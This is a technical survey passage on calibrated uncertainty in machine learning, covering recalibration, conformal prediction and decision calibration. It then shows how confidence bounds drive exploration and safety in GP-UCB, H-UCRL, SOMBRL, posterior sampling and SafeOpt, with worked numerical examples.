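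Kuleshov and colleagues state that the guarantee holds with enough data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result, gives the amount needed. With 1,000 calibration pairs, the shares in step 2 are within 0.043 of their true values at all levels simultaneously, with probability 0.95. That is accurate enough for a 50% interval, but far too inaccurate for a required miss rate of 0.001.

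A frequency-calibrated model can also be useless. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a forecast that ignores x and always returns the overall distribution of outcomes. They therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, meaning their intervals are narrow.

They tested the method on eight public datasets, measuring calibration error as the sum of squared differences between stated and observed frequencies over several confidence levels. Ensembles of five networks had errors from 0.027 to 0.242. If the sum covers ten levels, 0.242 corresponds to a typical difference of 16 percentage points. The recalibrated models were single networks that estimate uncertainty by dropout, which repeats the prediction with random units switched off. Their errors ranged from 0.015 to 0.065 and were lower than the ensemble's on every dataset.

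The comparison somewhat favours recalibration, because they did not recalibrate the ensembles. Recalibration slightly increased the error of a Bayesian linear regression on two of the eight datasets. In these experiments they fitted R on the training data and report no significant overfitting, although they advise using separate data.

### From recalibration to the joint condition

Curi and colleagues rely on this method when they claim that recalibrated networks can satisfy the joint condition. The claim is useful only if recalibration finds a valid β_n of reasonable size, since the existence of some β_n means little by itself. Four differences between what recalibration provides and what the joint condition requires make this difficult.

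Recalibration controls coverage averaged over inputs. Suppose the errors are normal, and the model's predicted standard deviation is correct at 95% of inputs but ten times too small at the other 5%. Multiplying the predicted standard deviation by 2.56 to get the half-width of each interval gives intervals that contain 95% of outcomes overall, but they contain 99% where the standard deviation is correct and 20% where it is too small. Extending the intervals to four true standard deviations on either side where it is too small would require a factor of 40, which would make the intervals elsewhere ten times wider than they need to be for the same coverage.

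Recalibration also aims for a certain share of misses rather than none. In a system without noise, y equals f(x), so every miss breaks the joint condition. A perfectly recalibrated 95% interval misses about 50 outcomes in an episode of 1,000 steps. Lowering the miss rate soon requires too much data. For 100 such episodes and δ = 0.05, the union bound allows a miss rate of one in two million per step, and estimating a rate that low takes millions of calibration pairs. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the inputs the system visits.

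The guarantee also applies to only one fitted model. A learning algorithm refits its networks after every episode, and each refitted network needs new calibration data. Recalibrating each time gives separate guarantees about averages, but no bound on the probability that at least one of them fails.

Finally, the inputs change with the policy, the rule the controller uses to choose its actions. In the example where 5% of the inputs are bad, a new policy that spends half its time on those inputs lowers the coverage from 95% to 60%. Kuleshov and colleagues warn that a change in the data distribution can make recalibrated estimates worse.

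Optimisation makes this change harmful because it tends to select inputs where the model's predictions are too optimistic. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs where f is zero, the predictions were already perfectly frequency calibrated, so recalibration would have changed nothing, yet the interval at the highest prediction almost never contained f.

### How recent papers justify the assumption

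Later work on model-based reinforcement learning has mostly kept the assumption and the citation. In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues assumed joint calibration for their exploration algorithm, calling the assumption natural and supporting it with a theorem for Gaussian processes. For Bayesian neural networks, they write only that calibration methods "perform very well in practice".

In *SOMBRL* (2025), Sukhija and colleagues prove their main results for Gaussian processes and functions of bounded norm. They add that the guarantees extend to other well-calibrated models, such as Bayesian neural networks, and cite Kuleshov and colleagues for the calibration of such networks. This claim is correct for networks that are well calibrated, but it leaves open whether any trained network is.

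Their experiments don't show that f stays within a known multiple of an ensemble's disagreement, which they use as the uncertainty for networks. The theory multiplies the uncertainty by a weight that grows with the square root of the information gain, but in practice they tune the weight. The method performs well on the largest task, which has 67 state variables and 21 control inputs. High reward is evidence that the disagreement leads the system to useful data, but an algorithm can explore well with deviations that only rank the inputs correctly.

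### Expected values under a calibrated model

Frequency calibration does have consequences for planning. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lemma about a model Q(y | x) with finitely many inputs and outcomes. The model is calibrated if, among the cases where it gives outcome y the probability p, y occurs with frequency p. Then for every function g,

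E[g(Y)] = E[ Σ_y Q(y | X) g(y) ],

where the right-hand side averages the model's expectation over the distribution of X. The proof is short. By calibration, the average of Q(y | X) equals the true probability of y. Multiplying by g(y) and summing over y gives the result.

They apply the lemma to a system with finitely many states, where x is a state-action pair and y is the next state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, discounted by a constant factor per step. They prove that a policy has the same value under any calibrated model of the dynamics as under the true dynamics.

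The theorem depends on its definitions of calibration and value. The model must be calibrated over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run, and the value is an average over those same states. The theorem does not cover the value from a particular starting state.

The printed proof also replaces the true dynamics with the model's for only one step and uses the true values after that. Applying the lemma to the model's own value function fixes this, but the repaired proof shows that the theorem depends very little on the model. Averaged over the policy's long-run states, the value is the average reward per step divided by one minus the discount factor. Anyone with enough data from the policy to check calibration could compute this average value directly from the rewards.

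The theorem does not help with planning, which requires comparing policies. In the paper's example, a good state has reward 1 and a bad state has reward −1. Suppose action a leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and action b with probability 0.1, whatever the current state. The data come from a policy that picks each action half the time. A model that ignores the action and always gives the good state probability 0.5 is calibrated for this policy, and it predicts the correct average reward of zero. For the policy that always picks a, the true average reward is 0.8, but the model still predicts zero. A model used to choose between policies would have to be calibrated for each of them.

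Malik and colleagues acknowledge the opposite case, in which an uncalibrated model works well because it ranks the actions correctly.

### What recalibration improved in experiments

Malik and colleagues first tested recalibration on bandit problems, using LinUCB, which fits a linear model and picks the option with the highest upper bound on its reward. The table shows the total reward over 2,000 rounds, averaged over ten trials.

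| Data | Original | Recalibrated | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Synthetic, beta | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic data, where the linear model is correct. It helped on the four real datasets, although the mushroom result is uncertain because the reported margins are about ±160 for each version. Even with recalibration, the algorithm earned far less than the best possible reward on the real data. A wrong model class limits performance even when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

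In a second test, a program ordered stock for 100 perishable supermarket items. Using the uncalibrated model, it wasted 3,148 units and fell short of demand by 17,358. Using the recalibrated model, it wasted 7,466 and fell short by 9,327, which reduced the total loss by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793. The text of the paper gives the reduction as 14%.

The third test used simulated robots and recalibrated an ensemble after every trial. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the recalibrated ensemble came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On all three robots, it did at least as well as the original ensemble. However, the plots show the highest reward reached so far, so they would not reveal a later decline.

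These are good reasons to recalibrate a model used for planning. All three tests measured reward or cost, so they don't show whether the bounds hold at every input.

### Recalibrating the predicted value

One can also recalibrate predicted values, since planning depends on them. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) does this for a policy that may differ from the one that collected the data. The target for a state is the next reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. A predictor is Bellman calibrated if, among states with the same predicted value, the average target equals that value. The method corrects a learned predictor by fitting a function of its output, as Kuleshov and colleagues do for probabilities.

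They prove that the root-mean-square error of the predicted values is at most

(√C/(1 − discount factor)) × (calibration error + refinement error).

The refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible correction that uses only the original prediction. The constant C measures how far the policy moves the states away from the data distribution, and equals 1 if there is no drift. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no drift, the multiplier is 100.

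A predictor that returns the same suitable number for every state is perfectly Bellman calibrated, but its refinement error still contains all the differences between states. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore describe their condition as a minimal requirement that does not guarantee accurate values. The theorem still makes explicit the information lost by the predictor and the drift of the states, both of which the result of Malik and colleagues leaves out.

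### Decisions that need less than joint calibration

A weaker condition is enough for decisions that depend only on averages. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) study a forecaster who sells one model to many users, such as clinics that diagnose skin lesions. The model returns a probability for each class. Each user has a loss for every combination of class and action, and a decision rule that turns the predicted probabilities into an action.

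The model is decision calibrated for a set of losses if every user can correctly compute the average loss of the relevant decision rules from the predictions alone:

average loss if outcomes followed the predictions = average loss under the true outcomes.

The average loss under the predictions must equal the true average loss for every loss in the set, combined with every rule that is optimal for some loss in the set. Users then know their average loss in advance, and none of these rules does better than choosing the action with the lowest predicted loss. That choice has the lowest average loss under the predictions by construction, and since the true averages equal the predicted ones, it also has the lowest true average loss.

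Suppose, for example, that missing a disease costs 10 and unnecessary treatment costs 1. The model predicts a probability of 0.2 for all 1,000 patients, but the true probability is 0 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half, so every prediction is wrong by 0.2. The predicted average costs are still correct, at 0.8 per patient for treating everyone and 2 for treating nobody, so treating everyone is the better of these two options. A doctor who could tell the groups apart would treat only the second, at an average cost of 0.3 per patient. Decision calibration does not cover the doctor's rule, which uses information about the patient beyond the prediction.

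Zhao and colleagues show that calibration for all losses is the same as requiring the full vector of predicted probabilities to match the frequencies. The data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of classes. If users choose among a limited number of actions, it grows only polynomially with the numbers of classes and actions. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although it needs only a moderate amount of data.

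Later work measures how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting imperfect predictions. The usual measure is swap regret, the loss they could have avoided by consistently replacing each chosen action with another. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) discusses a calibration error that limits swap regret but takes many samples to estimate. A smoother error is easier to work with, but when it is at most ε, the regret is only known to be of order √ε, and only for restricted users, such as those who add noise to the predictions.

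Forecasters can achieve calibration even when an opponent picks the outcomes, so calibration does not require a fixed data distribution. The difficulty depends on the number of possible outcomes. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), known algorithms keep the total swap regret after T rounds near √T when outcomes have two values. In high dimensions, the number of rounds needed to reach a calibration error of ε grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε. These guarantees apply only to averages over rounds.

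Decision calibration is therefore enough when only the average loss over a fixed population matters, the user acts on the prediction alone, and the actions don't affect which inputs come next. Choosing treatments for a steady stream of patients can come close to meeting these conditions. Controlling a system that must avoid every collision does not, and neither does searching all inputs for the highest prediction.

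### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces "given enough data" with an exact guarantee for any amount of data. In the common split version, the user sets aside m calibration pairs and computes a score for each, for example

s_i = |y_i − μ(x_i)| / σ(x_i).

For an allowed miss rate α, let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. The interval for a new input is μ(x) ± qσ(x). If the m old pairs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

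This follows from the same rank argument as for random norms, with the new score in place of the norm of f. For example, with 19 calibration pairs and α = 0.05, q is the largest score. The argument requires no assumption about f, the noise or the quality of the network, so a bad network only makes the intervals wide.

This guarantee is marginal because the probability averages over the new input and the calibration set, so coverage can be lower for a particular calibration set. With 19 pairs and continuous scores, coverage is below 85% for about one calibration set in 22. Since q is the same for every input, the intervals also have the same weakness as recalibrated ones at inputs where σ is too small.

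With finitely many inputs, one could calibrate at each input separately. For 1,000 inputs and a total failure probability of 0.05, the union bound allows a miss rate of 0.00005 at each. A finite q then requires at least 19,999 calibration readings at every input, or about 20 million in total. The union bound for a Gaussian process needs no calibration readings, because the assumption of normal errors determines the shape of the tail.

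### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

If a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input x in a continuous domain, for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals must be infinitely wide on average, no matter how much data it has. Lei and Wasserman proved this in 2014.

The argument resembles the one about hidden bumps. If 1,000 readings are taken at inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that any of them falls inside a given interval of width 10⁻⁶ around some x is at most 0.001. Suppose the distribution changes only inside this interval, so that the outcome there is always some number h. In at least 99.9% of cases, the readings are the same as before, and so is the prediction interval at x.

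The prediction interval must contain h with probability 0.95 under the changed distribution, and therefore with probability at least 0.949 under the original distribution. This holds for every number h, so the interval's average length is infinite.

A limit on how fast f can change would exclude the altered distribution. But the method would then rest on an assumption and need a constant, such as a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound, that cannot be verified from the data.

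### Conformal methods when the data shift

Exchangeability fails when a new policy visits different inputs from the old one. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) shows how this limits conformal methods even when no new data arrive. The method learns a policy from a fixed dataset and is more cautious where the members of an ensemble disagree. It computes a conformal quantile of the errors in the predicted values, then divides the disagreement at every state by this same quantile.

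Upadhyay states that the quantile sets a common scale and gives no guarantee for individual states. The coverage guarantee also holds only at the moment the quantile is computed, because the networks keep changing during training. The method's average score on nine simulated robot tasks was 85.2, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. In a test with a single random seed, removing the quantile lowered the score on one task from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the complete method averaged 101.6 over three seeds on the same task in the main results.

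One version of conformal prediction corrects for a shift in the input distribution by weighting each calibration pair by the ratio of the new density at x_i to the old one. This restores the marginal guarantee if the ratio is known and finite. It fails where the new policy reaches inputs that the old one never visited. The weights can also become extreme. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 recorded actions, the weight of the whole trajectory is 2^20, or about a million.

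An online version by Gibbs and Candès, which Upadhyay suggests as an extension, needs no density ratio. It adjusts the allowed miss rate a_t after every outcome:

a_{t+1} = a_t + s(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and s is a small step size. After a miss the next interval gets wider, and after a success it gets slightly narrower. If a_t falls to zero or below, the interval becomes the whole line and cannot miss. This keeps a_t within s of the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates over T steps then shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + s)/(sT).

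With α = a_1 = 0.1, s = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the share of misses lies between 9.1% and 10.9% for any sequence of data, however the policy changes. But the bound does not restrict when the misses happen, so a run that misses only at its 1,000 most dangerous steps still satisfies it, with a miss rate of exactly 10%.

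## Choosing actions by their confidence bounds

A decision-maker who trusts a learned model will usually pick the input with the highest prediction. That prediction may be the highest because the input is good or because the model overestimates it.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose option A is worth 1 and the model predicts this exactly. Option B is worth 0, but the model predicts either 2 or −2, with equal probability. Both predictions are right on average. But half the time B appears to be worth 2, so the decision-maker picks it and gets 0. On average, the chosen option has a predicted value of 1.5 and an actual value of 0.5.

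Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Write x̂ for the input with the highest prediction and x* for the input that is really best. If the predictions are unbiased, then averaging over their errors gives

E[μ(x̂)] ≥ E[μ(x*)] = f(x*) ≥ E[f(x̂)].

The first step holds because no prediction is higher than μ(x̂), and the last step holds because no input is better than x*. So the chosen input is worth less on average than predicted, unless the errors never change which input has the highest prediction. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the predictions with a prior, which removes the bias if the prior is right.

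Pointwise guarantees also fail when the input is chosen using the model's predictions, as the earlier example of 1,000 equally good inputs showed. With only 20 such inputs, the 95% interval at the highest prediction lies entirely above the true value with probability 0.40, compared with 0.025 at an input fixed in advance.

When someone chooses inputs repeatedly, the next measurement lowers a prediction that was too high at the chosen input. But if the prediction at the best input is too low, nobody picks that input, so no measurement corrects the error. Curi and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is zero. An algorithm that always measures where μ is highest finds an input with a value above zero and then keeps measuring there, even though a better input exists.

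Always measuring where σ is highest avoids this trap. Srinivas and colleagues note that this rule achieves at least 63% of the largest possible information gain. But it also measures inputs that are clearly bad, because it doesn't use the measured values to choose the next input.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

GP-UCB, the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, combines the two criteria. In iteration n it measures at the input x_n that maximises

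μ_{n−1}(x) + β_n σ_{n−1}(x).

An input can score highly because the model predicts a high value there or because the model knows little about it. If the bounds are valid, the loss in one iteration is limited:

f(x*) ≤ μ_{n−1}(x*) + β_n σ_{n−1}(x*) ≤ μ_{n−1}(x_n) + β_n σ_{n−1}(x_n)

f(x_n) ≥ μ_{n−1}(x_n) − β_n σ_{n−1}(x_n)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the regret of iteration n:

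f(x*) − f(x_n) ≤ 2β_n σ_{n−1}(x_n).

For example, if β_n = 5 and σ_{n−1}(x_n) = 0.1, the regret from choosing x_n instead of the best input is at most 1. We can compute this bound before the measurement, although we never observe the regret itself.

The proof uses the upper bound at the unknown point x* and the lower bound at x_n, which the algorithm picked because its upper bound was high. Only the middle step, from x* to x_n, follows from the selection rule alone. The proof limits the total regret only if both bounds hold in every iteration.

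A guarantee for one input fixed in advance is not enough, whether f is fixed or drawn from the prior. If f is fixed, so is x*, but x_n depends on the noise in earlier readings. If f is drawn from the prior, the posterior covers x_n because x_n is known given those readings. But x* depends on f and tends to be an input where f is higher than the model predicts. Jointly calibrated bounds cover both inputs at once.

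### Adding up the regret

The uncertainty at the chosen inputs cannot stay high forever, because each measurement there reduces it. Suppose k(x, x) ≤ 1 and the noise variance is λ. Since σ² is then at most 1,

σ²_{n−1}(x_n) ≤ log(1 + σ²_{n−1}(x_n)/λ) / log(1 + 1/λ).

The numerators, added up over N iterations, are twice the information gain of the readings, and therefore at most 2γ_N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the total regret R_N is at most N times the sum of the squared regrets. Combining these facts gives the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues:

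R_N ≤ β_N √( 8N γ_N / log(1 + 1/λ) ) for all N, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound is easy to compute for ten inputs with independent values, prior variance 1 and λ = 0.1. The information gain is largest when each input gets the same number of readings, so γ_N = 5 log(1 + N). The table uses δ = 0.05 and the β_N from the union bound.

| Iterations N | β_N | γ_N | Bound on the average regret |
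|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 35 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 46 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 58 | 0.33 |
| 10,000,000 | 8.7 | 81 | 0.045 |

Picking inputs at random would lose 1.54 per iteration on average, so the theorem's bound is not useful for the first thousand iterations, but the theorem does show that the average regret goes to zero. The best value among the measured inputs is at least as close to the maximum as the average is, so the search also finds a nearly optimal input.

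When f is drawn from the prior with a squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, the total regret over N iterations grows like √N times (log N)^((d+1)/2). The logarithmic factor can be larger than √N. For d = 6 and a million iterations, it is about 10,000, while √N is 1,000.

In practice the rule does much better than its bound guarantees. Srinivas and colleagues tested it on temperatures from 46 sensors in a building and traffic speeds from 357 sensors along a highway. The rule did about as well as expected improvement, a heuristic that picks the input with the largest expected gain over the best value so far. Expected improvement performed well without explicit confidence bounds, although it had no regret bound at the time.

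### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose option A is known to be worth 0.5. Readings of option B have normal noise with standard deviation 1, and after m readings the model's prediction for B is their average, with σ = 1/√m. β is constant in the table, which starts after one reading of B. The last column assumes that B's readings average to its true value.

| β | If B is worth 1: chance of dropping it after one reading | If B is worth 0: readings before dropping it |
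|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.00000002 | 100 |

Dropping the better option means losing 0.5 in every later iteration, because B gets no more readings that could change its bound and A's value is already known. Keeping the worse option too long loses 0.5 per reading, or about 50 in total for β = 5. This total loss grows with β², which helps explain why GP-UCB did better in simulations when Srinivas and colleagues divided β² by 5.

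Increasing β_n with n gives some protection against permanently dropping the best option. If the first reading of B is −2, the rule drops B at β = 2 but tries it again once β_n exceeds 2.5.

An invalid bound at the chosen input does less harm than an invalid upper bound at the best input. It can make a single choice worse than the theorem allows, but the algorithm then takes a measurement at that input and corrects the prediction.

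### Optimism about a learned system

For a system with states and actions, the decision-maker chooses a policy π. The expected total reward over an episode of H steps, if the system behaves like f, is J(f, π). Many practical algorithms are greedy, meaning that they pick the policy with the highest J(f, π), averaged over the model's uncertainty.

Greedy planning can fail if success is unlikely under the model and attempts are penalized. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches position 1 within three pushes. Each push reduces the total reward by 0.1 and moves the cart by the same unknown distance. The model's prediction for this distance has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so three pushes reach the goal with probability 0.01 under the model. The expected total reward for pushing is therefore 0.01 − 0.3 = −0.29, and the greedy policy never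 pushes. As a result, it collects no data on pushes that could change its behavior.

An optimistic planner instead maximises J(g, π) over both the policy π and the functions g in the plausible set. With β = 3, a push may move the cart by up to 0.4, so three pushes can reach the goal for a total of 0.7, and the planner tries them. The cart reaches the goal if each push really moves it 0.35, but if the real distance is 0.1, the new data narrow the bounds and the planner stops choosing pushes.

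Searching over all plausible functions is generally intractable, so H-UCRL, the algorithm of Curi and colleagues, turns the search into ordinary planning. It writes each plausible function as μ_{n−1} + β_{n−1} σ_{n−1} η, with every component of η between −1 and 1, and treats η as additional controls, one for each component of the state. In the planner's simulation, the real controls determine the action, and the additional ones determine where the next state falls within the bounds. Curi and colleagues call the additional ones hallucinated controls because the real system doesn't have them. The algorithm plans with both but sends only the real actions to the system. Any planner that works for a known system can therefore do the optimistic search, although it has more controls to optimise.

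### Why one-step bounds are enough

If f lies within the bounds at every input, the choice

η(s, a) = (f(s, a) − μ_{n−1}(s, a)) / (β_{n−1} σ_{n−1}(s, a))

is allowed, and with it the simulated system is exactly the real one. (Where σ is zero, the mean is already correct.) The planner's options thus include the true trajectory of every policy, however long the episode is. Nobody has to work out a confidence region for the state after 100 steps, because the planner applies the one-step bound again at each state that the simulation reaches.

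The regret argument is the same as for a single choice. Let g_n and π_n be the function and policy that the planner selects, and π* the best policy for f. Since f is in the plausible set,

J(f, π*) ≤ J(g_n, π_n), so J(f, π*) − J(f, π_n) ≤ J(g_n, π_n) − J(f, π_n).

The regret is at most the difference between the return predicted in planning and the return the same policy actually achieves. Curi and colleagues bound this difference by the model's uncertainty along the real trajectory, multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The proof requires the confidence bounds to hold at every state the best policy would visit and every state the chosen policy does visit, and neither set is known in advance.

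### Experiments with H-UCRL

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning on simulated robots, using ensembles of five neural networks and a penalty that grows with the size of the action. In the first task, a motor must swing a pendulum upright. The reward is positive only near the top, so doing nothing scores zero and small movements score below zero because of the penalty.

Without a penalty, all methods solved the task. With a penalty weight of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded in only some runs. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded reliably, and it did so with a Gaussian process model and with two kinds of ensemble.

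| Task | State variables | Controls | Steps per episode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 400 | Only H-UCRL succeeds at the highest penalty |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 14 | 7 | 150 | All methods equal after 50 episodes |
| The same, with reward only near the target | 14 | 7 | 150 | H-UCRL better, especially at high penalties |
| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | 17 | 6 | 1,000 | H-UCRL better over 250 episodes, even without a penalty |

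The two reaching tasks differ only in their reward. When the reward rises steadily as the arm approaches the target, even a greedy policy gets useful feedback from its first movements. Optimism therefore helps most when an agent must take actions that lower its reward before it gets any benefit. The results are averages over only five random seeds.

### Uncertainty as a reward

H-UCRL becomes expensive when the state has many components. A simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 controls would need 88 controls in the planner. *SOMBRL*, by Sukhija and colleagues, avoids the extra controls. It plans with the mean prediction μ_n alone and adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward of each step:

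r(s, a) + w_n ‖σ_n(s, a)‖.

If the bonus is large enough, the resulting score is an upper bound on the policy's true value. To prove this, Sukhija and colleagues replace the true dynamics with the mean prediction one step at a time. Each replacement shifts the next state by at most a multiple of β_n σ_n. Because the system has normal noise, the distributions of the next state before and after the shift overlap, so the expected later reward changes only in proportion to the shift divided by the noise level. Adding up these changes gives a sufficient weight,

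w_n = C H (1 + √p) β_{n−1} / (noise standard deviation),

where p is the number of state variables and C is at least the maximum reward per step and the maximum uncertainty.

This weight can be very large. With C = 1, 100 steps, four state variables, β = 5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it is 15,000. An uncertainty of 0.01 then adds a bonus of 150 to a step whose real reward is at most 1. The bonus would outweigh the task reward until the model was extremely accurate, so it makes sense that Sukhija and colleagues tune the weight in practice.

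For a fixed number of steps, the bound on total regret over N episodes is of order γ_N^(3/2) √N. With the squared-exponential kernel, the average regret therefore goes to zero as N grows. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, the known growth rate of γ_N implies the same result only if ν is greater than the number of state and action variables combined. This condition excludes most kernels that people use for robots.

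In tests with Gaussian processes on two small control tasks, SOMBRL outperformed H-UCRL, which also needed about three times as much computing time. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that H-UCRL did worse because its planning problem is harder to solve. With neural networks, adding the bonus to Dreamer, an algorithm that learns from images, made little difference on most tasks. But it helped on Venture, a video game with rare rewards in which Dreamer without the bonus never scored.

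They also taught a real remote-controlled car to park by drifting, rewarding it only near the goal. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. The same method without the bonus worked in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was. In simulation, the two versions performed similarly when the reward gave feedback throughout the manoeuvre.

### Exploring without a task

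If the weight on uncertainty grows without limit, the reward no longer matters and the algorithm only explores. This is useful when engineers want one model for many later tasks. OPAX, the 2023 exploration algorithm of Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, plans each episode to collect as much information about f as possible. It scores each step by summing log(1 + σ²/λ) over the state's components, the same expression as in the regret proof.

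In a bandit problem, the learner can measure directly at the most uncertain input, but a robot first has to reach that input, and the route depends on dynamics it is still learning. OPAX therefore also uses hallucinated controls to try routes that are plausible but not certain to work. Joint calibration ensures that the real routes are among those the planner considers. It also ensures that a small uncertainty at the end implies a small error, as long as β_n has not grown too much.

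### Planning against an opponent

Ganguly and colleagues apply the condition to systems that someone else also influences. In their example, a car merges into a busy lane while other drivers react to it, perhaps by blocking its way. The next state depends on both the car's action and an opponent's. The car must earn a high reward while keeping a second quantity, such as a safety score, above a limit, even against the worst-case opponent.

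The algorithm uses the plausible set both optimistically and pessimistically. It first chooses the car's policy against the opponent that would hurt that policy most, with the hallucinated controls set in the car's favour. This step relies on the upper bounds to keep good policies under consideration. The algorithm then chooses a training opponent for this policy with the hallucinated controls set against the car, using the lower bounds to find dangerous opponents.

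Ganguly and colleagues call calibration "crucial for exploration" because without it, a model's uncertainty does not provably lead the algorithm to useful data. For models with suitable bounds, they prove that the average regret and the average shortfall below the safety limit both go to zero. They count only shortfalls, so a good episode cannot cancel a bad one. However, the algorithm uses an optimistic estimate of the car's safety score when it chooses a policy. It can therefore try unsafe policies early on, and the theorem limits only their total shortfall.

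### Acting on a random draw from the posterior

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores without explicit confidence bounds, so there is no β_n to choose. Before each episode, the algorithm draws one function from the posterior and follows the best policy for that function. In the cart example, the goal is reachable in about one draw in a hundred, so the algorithm would first push after about 100 episodes on average, while the optimistic planner would push in the first. If the prior is right, waiting can be reasonable, because pushing has only a 1% chance of success.

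The regret proof replaces the optimistic inequality with an equality. Let g_n be the drawn function and π_n its best policy. Given the data, g_n and f have the same distribution, so J(g_n, π_n) and J(f, π*) have the same average. It follows that

E[ J(f, π*) − J(f, π_n) ] = E[ J(g_n, π_n) − J(f, π_n) ].

Earlier analyses bounded the right-hand side with confidence sets, even though the algorithm does not use them. According to Flynn and colleagues, for Gaussian processes this leads to regret bounds that grow at least linearly with the information gain. They instead use chaining to obtain a bound of order H√(γT) over T total steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ is the expected information gain from the readings the algorithm takes. This γ is never more than the maximum information gain.

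The corresponding bound for H-UCRL contains the maximum information gain to the power (H + 1)/2. If both information gains are 100 and an episode has H = 10 steps, this factor is 10¹¹, while the factor for posterior sampling is 10. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the H-UCRL bound holds for every function of limited complexity, while the posterior sampling bound holds only on average over the prior.

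Flynn and colleagues also show that the states stay in a ball whose radius grows only as √(log T). For the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1, five state and action variables, actions of size at most 1 and 10,000 steps, their formula gives a radius of about 1,300. This bound is very loose, but unlike a radius based on a Lipschitz constant, it never grows exponentially with episode length. Like the earlier argument for unbounded domains, the proof bounds the values of f rather than its slopes, so the Gaussian process must model the next state itself.

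The theorem requires only mild smoothness, so it covers even rough Matérn kernels. But it assumes that the prior is correct, the algorithm can draw from the exact posterior, and it can find the best policy for each draw. Posterior sampling thus replaces the assumption that the bounds are valid with an assumption about the whole distribution of functions.

This matters for neural networks, where the draws are only approximate. Flynn and colleagues write that posterior sampling usually performs better than other principled methods, but it did worse than H-UCRL in the experiments of Curi and colleagues, who approximated posterior sampling by picking one network from the ensemble for each episode. On the pendulum with a penalty weight of 0.1, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each solved the task in one run out of five, and with a weight of 0.2 no ensemble size solved it.

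Curi and colleagues looked for the cause. The networks' one-step predictions varied enough, and training all networks on the same data made no difference. Two approximations of Gaussian process draws also failed whenever there was a penalty. In the most informative test, which used the models H-UCRL had learned after one episode, optimistic planning found a way to swing the pendulum up in simulation, but no policy could do so in any single network.

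Their explanation is that H-UCRL can follow the most favourable prediction at each step, whereas a single network's predictions may be favourable in one region and unfavourable in the next. Representing every combination of five networks' predictions over 10 steps would require an ensemble of 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, networks. Some of these combinations may be impossible for any realistic system, so H-UCRL also explores possibilities that a correct posterior would rule out.

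## Safety guarantees and plans of many steps

When an algorithm searches for the highest value, an invalid bound at a chosen input usually leads to one bad measurement, which then corrects the model. If the bad choice crashes a drone or injures a patient, the correction comes too late. Suppose each of 1,000 trials is unsafe with probability 0.001, independently of the others. Unsafe trials hardly lower average performance, but the probability of at least one is 0.63.

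Optimistic search mainly needs a valid upper bound at the best input, whereas safe search needs a valid lower bound at every input it uses to justify a trial. If an input's lower bound is too high, the input looks safer than it is, and the algorithm is more likely to try it.

### SafeOpt

The SafeOpt algorithm searches for the maximum of f while avoiding every input where f is below a threshold h. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to a flying robot, where x is the controller's settings and f(x) is its performance. The search starts from settings that engineers already know to be safe.

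The algorithm needs this starting set S_0 and a Lipschitz constant L of f. Let ℓ_n(x) be the highest lower bound at x so far and u_n(x) the lowest upper bound, with ℓ_n(x) at least h on S_0. The safe set in iteration n is

S_n = { x′ : ℓ_n(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x in S_{n−1} }.

With h = 0 and L = 2, a lower bound of 0.8 at x = 0 certifies all inputs from −0.4 to 0.4 as safe. If a measurement at 0.4 then gives a lower bound of 0.5 there, the safe set extends to 0.65.

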